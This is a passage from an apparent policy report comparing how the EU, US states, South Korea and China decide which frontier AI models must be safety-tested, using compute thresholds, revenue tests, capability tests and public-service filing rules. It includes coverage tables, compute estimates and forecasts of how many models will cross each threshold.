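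The developer also has a financial interest in the result. A higher rating can mean delays, extra computing costs and restrictions that annoy customers. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. The Astra and Opus 4 decisions show that companies sometimes accept the consequences of a higher rating. They are weaker evidence about findings that a model has not reached a level, because those findings save the company money. Independent reviewers would therefore learn most from checking those findings.

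Developers can also change the consequences of a rating. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped that unconditional promise. OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the competitor has done so, announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the competitor.

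Companies need some freedom to revise their thresholds, because a level may be badly chosen or safety researchers might discover a danger that the original thresholds don't cover. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, described the High cyber threshold as vague and the Critical one as sounding "extremely high". OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level less than 17 months after publishing that version.

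State laws that require a framework still let developers choose the levels. The US government's cyber benchmark could provide an independent check on ratings such as Astra's if its threshold were not secret. A simpler safeguard would be for companies to fix their definitions before testing a model. If a company changed a level during the tests, it could report the result under both the old and new wording, so that readers could see whether the new definition had changed the result.

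## South Korea and China: a compute line and a test of public reach

South Korea and China both require some developers to assess the safety of their AI, but they select those developers very differently. South Korea's AI Basic Act sets its compute threshold at the American figure of 10^26 operations, and when the law took effect, the government said that no model in the world met all the law's criteria. China has no compute threshold and instead requires an assessment of generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence opinion. More than 1,200 services have completed the process.

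### What South Korea's Act regulates

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with its enforcement decree, the government regulation that supplies the details. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*, it is the second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's, and the first to apply in full. Most of the act promotes the AI industry.

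The regulatory part covers generative AI, high-impact AI and high-performance AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Companies that offer generative AI must label what it produces. AI counts as high-impact if it is used in one of ten sensitive areas, such as health care, hiring, lending or nuclear power, so even a weak model can qualify. Only the high-performance category depends on training compute. A system can be both high-impact and high-performance, in which case both sets of duties apply (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*).

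### 10^26 FLOP and the conditions attached to it

The decree sets the compute threshold for high-performance AI at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP, following the figure in Biden's 2023 order. To fall under the safety duties, a model must also meet further conditions, usually given as using the most advanced technology of its time and having a potentially broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the Ministry of Science and ICT, told reporters that the government would weigh compute, technical level and other conditions together, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026).

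Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which discusses an earlier draft, describes rules for systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk. Under that reading, the ministry could have designated a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The ministry's later account implies instead that a model must meet every condition. So a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but two years behind its rivals would be a frontier model in California, but might not be high-performance AI in South Korea.

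### The safety duties and the penalties

Article 32 of the Act requires the developer of a covered model to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the results to the ministry. Baker Botts explains that a separate ministry notice sets out how to do this. The duties start during development, so a developer could hardly comply without assessing the model before release. As in California, though, an assessment is not necessarily a test. The Act does not require the ministry's approval before release.

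South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, whereas the EU can fine a company 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, and disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore probably receive an order first and be fined only if it ignored the order.

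The ministry has also promised that, for at least the first year, it will in principle advise companies rather than investigate or fine them. This period could end as early as 22 January 2027. The duties already apply, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo reminds companies in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column on high-impact AI.

### The claim that no model qualifies

Two days before the Act took effect, Kim said that no AI "at home or abroad" met the criteria for high-performance AI. He described the safety duties as preparation for much more powerful systems. A second report, ZDNet Korea's *"규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026), makes the narrower claim that no South Korean model qualifies.

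The narrower claim is easy to believe, since a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $100 million at 2024 prices. The broader claim is doubtful if compute is the main test, because Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took several times 10^26 operations. Grok 4 was also among the most advanced models at release, so the technology condition is unlikely to have excluded it. Either the ministry does not accept outside estimates of compute, or its risk condition is hard to meet.

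If the risk condition decides whether a model is covered, the trigger is partly circular, like a capability test. The ministry could judge a model's risk from published test results, but a developer planning a new model would not know in advance whether it would meet the condition.

One South Korean industry representative told ZDNet Korea that a model above 10^26 FLOP is not always dangerous to society, and that the law needs another criterion besides compute. Another complained that nobody knows how the government will judge risk, and warned that developers might lose the will to build models without clear standards. The ministry replied that compute is one tool for judging future risks, not an absolute criterion. This answers the first objection but strengthens the second, because developers can calculate how much compute a model used but not how an official will judge its risk.

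The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, also disliked the threshold. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls the threshold "blunt" and recommends oversight based on how systems perform.

A bill from August 2026, sponsored by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and others, would add another route to coverage by letting the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that the present law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no proper safety regime for dangerous models. Their proposal resembles the European Commission's power to designate a model below the EU's compute threshold. An (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June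 and 3 August.

### Revenue and users decide who needs a representative

The Act also uses revenue and user numbers, but for a different purpose. It applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the South Korean market, and Article 36 requires the larger ones to appoint a representative in the country. The figures usually given for the decree are:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year;
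- revenue of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) from AI services in the previous year; or
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea over three months.

Meeting any one of these is enough. The representative gives the ministry a contact inside the country, including for safety reports. A foreign company whose photo-editing app has 2 million daily users in South Korea would need a representative, even if the app's model took only 10^22 operations to train and so fell outside the safety duties in Article 32. A foreign laboratory with a high-performance model and few sales could have those duties without needing a representative, which would make them harder for the ministry to enforce.

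### China's trigger: a public service that can influence opinion

China's rules focus more on the service than on the model behind it. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If such a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

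The phrase is older than today's chatbots. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules, finds it in the 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms and the one on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, sound and video) that took effect in January 2023. Both came from a system for controlling online information. A video platform's algorithm can spread a rumour or help organise a protest, and Chinese officials worry that a chatbot with millions of users could do the same.

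The Interim Measures attach no number to the phrase, so a provider does not have to reach a certain audience size before it files. In practice, a general chatbot open to everyone is covered from the start. The regulator considers whom the service is for and what it could do, both of which the provider knows before launch. By contrast, a model can meet the EU's criterion of 10,000 business users only after release.

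The Measures set no compute threshold and no revenue threshold either. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens and opens it to the public as a chatbot:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the European Commission's threshold for treating a model as general-purpose and about one 5,000th of South Korea's threshold, but the start-up would still have to file in China.

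### Filing, registration and the latest count

A provider submits its assessment to the local branch of the regulator, and the filing is complete once the national office accepts it. The Beijing city government reported in February 2026 that its one-to-one guidance for companies had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Companies in Beijing had filed 216 large models by then.

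The provider of an app that uses somebody else's filed model through an API (a connection between two pieces of software) only has to register with the local branch. For example, a travel company that adds a chatbot based on a filed model can rely on the model developer's assessment. The app must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice published on 20 November.

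| | End of 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services filed nationally | 748 | 1,112 | 1,245 |
| Apps and functions registered locally | 435 | 731 | 955 |

Filing has accelerated. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 446 new national filings in all of 2025, while the first ten months of 2026 added 497. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these figures do not count models or companies. One company can file several services.

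Many of the filed services must be far from the frontier, because no country has over a thousand leading models. Ten of the services filed from July to October provide generative AI directly on mobile phones, according to the regulator's notice and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). A model has to be fairly small to run on a phone.

### What the Chinese tests measure

Providers test their services against a published standard. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024, and a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version requires three banks of test questions, and testers draw a random sample from each.

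| What the questions check | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Whether it refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Whether it answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

With the smallest permitted samples, a model passes if at least 900 of its 1,000 answers are acceptable, it refuses at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions, and it refuses no more than 15 of the 300 harmless ones. The last test stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. The harmless questions include some about Chinese history, culture and politics, which a cautious developer might otherwise block.

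The main question bank covers 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", including violence, pornography and calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine. The tests therefore deal mainly with what the model says to ordinary users.

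The Chinese standard measures how often the finished service gives an acceptable answer, whereas the dangerous-capability tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run look for the most that a model can do for a determined attacker. A model could pass the Chinese test by declining to write an attack on a power station, even if it could write one for somebody who got around its refusals. The pass mark also suits objectionable content better than catastrophic risks. A regulator may tolerate a biased remark in one answer out of ten, but a single set of working instructions for a biological weapon could cause a disaster.

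### Internal use, business customers and published weights

The Interim Measures exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train the country's most capable model and use it internally without filing it. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act and California's law require large developers to report on risks from internal use.

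Under the usual reading, a service sold only to businesses also falls outside the filing rule, as long as the public cannot use it. If a business customer builds a public app on the model, the app must be registered, which is much easier if the model has been filed. Developers that sell to businesses therefore have a commercial reason to file even where the rule does not require it.

A developer can publish a model's weights without the content tests, because publishing weights is not in itself a service to the public. Anyone who runs the downloaded model as a public chatbot in China has to file that chatbot. The exemption leaves a large gap because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models.

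China's export rules, which are meant to keep important technology from leaving the country, have begun to cover published weights. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. A week later Chinese state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The controls do not require developers to test whether a model is dangerous.

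### Whether China has a trigger for catastrophic risk

None of the main Chinese measures of 2025 and 2026 makes testing depend on a model's potential for catastrophe. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and sets no threshold for compulsory testing. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call in general terms for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

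The new rules on human-like interaction, in force since July 2026, again focus on the relationship between a service and its users. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that they cover AI companions and similar products, and require security measures from launch to shutdown. A draft from December 2025 would have required a security assessment once a service had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Such thresholds make sense for a risk such as emotional dependence, which grows with the number of people exposed, but are less useful for biological weapons, where one user may be enough to cause the harm.

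A general AI law in China could add a different trigger. The country's main planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on such a law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### Few models or many

Suppose one company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a very advanced model that it sells only to businesses, and another uses 10^22 to train a simple public chatbot. South Korea's safety duties could apply only to the first model, and only if it also met the conditions on technology and risk. China would require only the second company to file, until somebody built a public service on the first model.

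South Korea's high threshold places almost no burden on its own industry at present, but it also leaves the ministry without safety reports to learn from. A South Korean company that used 4 × 10^25 operations to match a leading foreign model would have no duties under Article 32. China's regulator has years of experience with filings and can make a company fix a product before the public uses it. But most of that work goes into products that pose little catastrophic risk, and the strongest models can stay outside the system while their developers keep them in-house.

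## The same models measured against each trigger

South Korea and China are an extreme case, but most pairs of rules treat some models differently. The thresholds alone do not show how much the rules differ, because one is based on computing operations and another on sales or hacking ability. Applying every rule to the same models gives a more direct comparison.

### Nine models and six triggers

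In the table below, a model is "covered" if it would subject its developer to the rule's main duties to assess or test it. For SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, those are the duties of large developers. Under the 2026 US order, a model is covered if the NSA has designated it, and in China if the provider must file a service based on it. The table ignores start dates and grace periods, and treats the FRONTIER Act as if Congress had passed it.

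| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | 2026 US order | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Covered | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unknown | Covered | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unknown | Not covered | Not covered |
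| Kimi K3 | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Mistral Large 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
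| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | About 3.5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Evo 2 (DNA sequences) | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Some of these estimates are more certain than others. Epoch AI says Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run it knows of. Its estimate would have to be five times too high for the model's true figure to be only 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek made the small distilled model by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on answers from its own much larger R1. Epoch AI gives 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which implies about 3.5 × 10^24 for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on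 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the usual formula gives 2.2 × 10^24.

Neither developer has published the training compute of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The EU column can still mark them as covered because the Act's legal test is capability, and both were among the most capable models at release. California's law has no capability test. Both developers earn far more than its revenue threshold of $500 million a year, so coverage depends only on whether each model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Both probably did, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

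Active parameter counts help estimate which thresholds the large Chinese models have crossed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 340 trillion. Both are almost certainly below the American threshold. Kimi K3 has probably crossed the European threshold, which would take only 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 34 trillion and could be on either side.

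The framework for the 2026 US order excludes downloadable models, so it does not cover the models in the last six rows. The status of the other three is unknown because the NSA does not announce its designations. In the South Korean column, Grok 4 is "not covered" only because the ministry said in January that no model qualified. Astra and Opus 5.5 came out after that statement. In China, DeepSeek and Moonshot run public chatbots, but the other developers do not appear to use the remaining models in any public service in the mainland.

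No model is marked as covered under every trigger, and two are marked as covered under none. One of those two, Evo 2, used about 22 times the compute threshold for reporting biological models in the revoked 2023 order. Twelve of the 54 answers are unknown, and eight of those are for Astra and Opus 5.5, the models that matter most.

### Mistral Large 4 and the missing token count

Mistral Large 4, the French company's flagship, shows how one unpublished number can leave a model's legal status open. Mistral (2026) gives it 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token. The number of training tokens at which it reaches the European threshold is:

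10^25 ÷ (6 × 52 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^13, or 32 trillion tokens

Mistral has not published the number of tokens it trained the model on. If it used 40 trillion, training took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the law presumes that the model is a systemic-risk model. If it used 25 trillion, training took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption does not apply. Reports on the October preview gave 49 billion active parameters, which would raise the number of tokens needed to trigger the presumption to 34 trillion.

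The hardware gives a second estimate. Mistral trained the model from scratch in two months on about 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* gives 3,800. Such a chip can perform roughly 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Two months is about 5.3 million seconds, and at 40 per cent of peak speed the total would be:

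3,800 × (5.3 × 10^6) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This is twice the threshold, which the chips would have reached by averaging only 20 per cent of their peak speed. But 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP would imply training on about 64 trillion tokens, four times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. That seems high, so the chips may have run less efficiently or spent part of the two months on other work. The hardware evidence makes it more likely than not that Large 4 is above the threshold.

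Later training could also have pushed the model over the threshold. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that three weeks of reinforcement learning followed the preview of 6 October. If the preview had been trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would have used 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Three more weeks on all 3,800 chips at 10 per cent of peak speed would have added 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP and brought the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above it.

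news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that Mistral's documents do not state how the company classifies the model under the AI Act. Mistral should have its own estimate and may have notified the Commission privately.

If the model is above 10^25, Mistral could try to rebut the presumption by pointing to the Large 4 preview's score on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, which was 38.4 against 52.7 for GPT-6 Astra. Large 4's hacking results would make that argument harder. Tom's Hardware reports that it solved 81.7 per cent of the tasks in one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, which Mistral calls the highest score of any model.

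Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Mistral planned to give cybersecurity companies and state authorities private access to Large 4 before publishing the weights, so they could examine its hacking abilities. They would have this chance whatever the model's legal status. A country might leave this testing out if it counted only the tests its law required, but if it counted all tests, it could credit its law with something the company chose to do.

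### How many models are above 10^25 and 10^26

The fullest public count comes from Epoch AI, which lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It names another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). The newest entries date from around the middle of 2025, so the list omits Grok 4 and every model from 2026. Including Grok 4 makes three models above 10^26, and the real number is almost certainly higher.

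Epoch AI looked for candidates among recent releases from seven companies with enough chips for very large training runs, then searched benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It calculated a model's compute from the parameters and tokens, or from the chips and training time, where the developer had published them. For many other language models, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. It plotted scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score.

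Epoch AI checked this last method on models with known compute and found it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Training Qwen 2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, enough for the model to be presumed a systemic risk.

Only nine of the 33 estimates have Epoch AI's "high-precision" label. Ten are "speculative", and eight of those have no figure. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are on the list because they probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and because OpenAI has the chips to train on that scale. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so any of them could be below the threshold if its estimate is off by 30 per cent, the error the European Commission tolerates in a developer's own estimate. The developer of one of the six, Inflection-2.5, reported using 40 per cent of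 GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI assumed a higher figure, 1.0 × 10^25, because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much.

Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes California's threshold of 10^26. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore tell whether the model meets California's definition of a frontier model, even though the company released it under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

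The number of models the EU covers could be larger or smaller than the 33 on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only publicly known models and treats versions built on the same training run as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training at the time, and may include models that nobody has offered in Europe.

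### Whether the model or the developer makes the difference

Two rules can give different results because of how they treat the model or how they treat the company behind it. Changing one while keeping the other the same shows which is responsible. The EU covers Llama 3.1 405B and California does not. Neither result would change if Meta had no revenue, so the difference is entirely due to how the rules treat the model.

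If a laboratory with total sales of $20 million had trained Grok 4, the EU would still cover the model. The laboratory would have only the lightest duties in California and under the FRONTIER Act, because its sales would be too low for the stricter duties even though the model would be large enough.

The size of the developer doesn't change the result for any of the nine models in the table. The six that California leaves out all fall short on compute, and the companies behind the other three have ample revenue. This is partly because the table uses well-known models, which tend to come from companies that sell them. A revenue test matters most for laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence, which have no published model to include.

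Mistral could become a real example if its next model takes more than 10^26 operations to train. It raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to news.at, but a revenue test would not count that money.

The right response to a gap in coverage depends on its cause. If a rule misses a dangerous model because its training was efficient, officials need a better measure of danger. But when the model is exempt because its developer is small, the legislature has usually decided to accept the risk to spare small companies the cost. A government reporting on its coverage should therefore state how many models meet the rule's criteria for models and how many of those are exempt because of their developer's size.

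Even with exact compute figures, compute and capability triggers could select different models for testing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A capability trigger would treat these models alike even if a compute threshold separated them.

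Whether a model meets a capability trigger can depend on which version the testers receive. In the hacking test on which Large 4 scored about 82 per cent, Astra scored 0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 per cent, because both declined tasks. A government that tested only the public versions would rank Large 4 far above Astra, even though OpenAI gave Astra its highest hacking rating. Two governments could use the same test and threshold yet designate different models because only one had access to versions without refusals.

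Some disagreements are about how a model is released rather than its ability or the company's size. From 6 to 29 October, Mistral offered Large 4 only through services it controlled or approved, and then it let anyone download the model. Under the framework for the US order, publishing a closed model's weights would make it ineligible for review, even if its abilities had not changed.

### How three governments can all report full compliance

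Suppose three countries each promise to "test every frontier model before release". Country A defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Country B requires more than 10^26 FLOP and a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. Country C uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count. These are simplified versions of the European, Californian and 2026 US triggers. Assume all three countries make testing compulsory and test equally thoroughly, so they differ only in which models they cover.

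Companies release five models in all three countries in the same year:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Developer's revenue | Hacking ability | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | $5 billion | Strong | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| 2 | 6 × 10^24 | $800 million | Strong | Does not test | Does not test | Tests |
| 3 | 4 × 10^25 | $3 billion | Weak | Tests | Does not test | Does not test |
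| 4 | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | Strong | Tests | Does not test | Tests |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Weak | Tests | Tests | Does not test |

At the end of the year, Country A reports testing four of four frontier models, Country B two of two, and Country C three of three. Each country can truthfully claim 100 per cent compliance, but only Model 1 was tested in all three.

If hacking is the main worry, Country C did best, because it tested all three strong models. Country A tested two of them and Country B one. The ranking could change with a different danger. If Model 3 gave expert help with biological weapons, for example, only Country A would have tested it. Outsiders would also be unable to check Country C's result.

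Countries A and B are easier to compare because every model above 10^26 FLOP is also above 10^25. If both countries count operations in the same way, Country A tests every model that Country B does. Country C's trigger covers some, but not all, of the models covered by each of the others, and no conversion between FLOP and test scores could make it equivalent to either.

A country can also raise its compliance rate by covering fewer models. Suppose Country B failed to test Model 5, one of the two models it covers. Its rate would fall to 50 per cent. If it then raised the revenue threshold to $3 billion, Model 5 would no longer count as a frontier model, and the rate would return to 100 per cent without any additional testing.

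### Publishing the list of covered models

The simplest remedy is for each government to publish the names of the models its rule covers. In the example, readers would see that Country B's list had two names and Country A's had four. The AI Act already requires the European Commission to publish such a list, subject to trade secrets. China publishes the names of filed services. The FRONTIER Act would create a public registry, but the Office of Rep. Trahan describes it as a registry of developers, so it would name the covered companies but not their models.

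A list is most useful if it gives the reason for each entry, such as compute, designation or a test result. It should also include models that the authority examined and decided not to cover, so that readers can tell them apart from models that officials never knew about. To protect product plans, a government could wait until the day of a model's release to add it.

A government could publish only a range for each model's compute, since developers may object to revealing how much they used. Three ranges would be enough for the current thresholds: below 10^25, from 10^25 to 10^26, and above 10^26. Publishing them would settle seven of the twelve unknown answers in the table of nine models, including the EU status of Mistral Large 4. It would also reveal far less than Meta did when it published the figures for Llama 3.1.

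If the threshold is classified, outsiders could still estimate it after enough designations by comparing the named models with those missing from the list. The harm would be modest because the estimate would not disclose the test tasks. The US government could reduce it further by publishing the names a few months late.

The main weakness of a published list is that it contains only models the authority knows about. If a developer underestimates its compute or never volunteers for a test, the list may omit its model and still look complete.

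### Reporting against a shared list

A shared reference list would solve part of that problem. An independent body would choose the most important models each year, and every government would report whether it had tested each one before release. All governments would then use the same denominator, so Country B could no longer improve its result by narrowing its definition. With the five models in the example, Country A would report four out of five, Country B two and Country C three.

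Governments should count unknown answers instead of dropping them. For the nine models in the first table, that gives a range:

| Rule | Known to be covered | Unknown | Possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 4 | 3 | 4 to 7 of 9 |
| California SB 53 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 of 9 |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 of 9 |
| 2026 US order | 0 | 3 | 0 to 3 of 9 |
| South Korea | 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 of 9 |
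| China | 2 | 0 | 2 of 9 |

A wide range would put pressure on a government to publish more. A higher score is not always better, though, because some models on the list may not need testing, and the EU's score does not improve when it leaves out a harmless one.

The scores would therefore depend heavily on which models were chosen. If the list contained only the models with the most training compute, countries with compute thresholds would score well almost automatically. It might be fairer to follow Epoch AI's search, which combined large developers' releases with benchmark leaders and popular downloads. That method would still miss specialised tools, so biological models would need their own list, chosen by experts in the field.

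Keeping a list of models up to date is feasible. Epoch AI runs an automated search every week and aims to add major models to its database within two weeks of release. Checking each government's answers would take more work, and the checker would need evidence of when the tests took place. The list could not include models that companies use only internally, unless the developers disclosed them. Those models can be the most capable, so a government could score well and still miss them.

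### Covering any model that meets one trigger

The first two remedies make differences in coverage visible. Covering any model that meets at least one of several triggers would reduce those differences. If all three countries in the example adopted each other's triggers as alternatives, each would test all five models, including the efficient one that Country A misses and the one from a small company that Country B misses.

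The EU comes closest to this approach because the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models than any US state law and lists direct designation among the differences. Alternative triggers work only if officials find out about efficient models and developers cannot refuse a capability test.

The drawback is more false positives. In the example, the countries would test five models thoroughly to find three with strong hacking abilities. They could save much of that effort by giving all five a short screening test and fully testing only the ones that did well.

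Legislators would also have to choose which conditions should be enough on their own to require testing. Compute, capability and designation can each identify a model, but revenue cannot. Legislators who want to protect start-ups can still use revenue to decide who pays for the tests, or which developers must hire an auditor, once a model has met another trigger.

If countries can choose among alternative triggers, their promises are comparable only when they choose the same ones. Governments that cannot agree on a common set could instead recognise each other's decisions, so that a model covered in one country would need testing in every participating country where its developer offers it. Country B could keep its own definition and still learn from Country A's list that Models 3 and 4 needed a test. Country B could add Model 2 only if Country C disclosed that it had designated that model,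 and would have to accept the decision without seeing the threshold behind it.

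## How fixed compute lines age, and proposals to update or replace them

A fixed compute threshold would cover a different set of models each year, even if every government adopted the same one. As budgets grow, more models exceed it. Better training methods also let developers stay below the threshold while building models as capable as those above it.

### How many models may cross by 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, then worked in three steps:

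1. They projected the total computing used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. This is a weighted average of two growth rates, 6.3-fold from the historical data and 3.4-fold from another forecast, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other work.
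3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes, following past patterns. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 per cent of it.

They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models by the end of each year, with the 90 per cent interval in brackets.

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
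|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Going by the medians, 48 models would cross the European threshold in 2028 alone, almost one a week. Some would not come under EU law, because their developers may never offer them in Europe. But the forecast leaves out versions that other companies modify.

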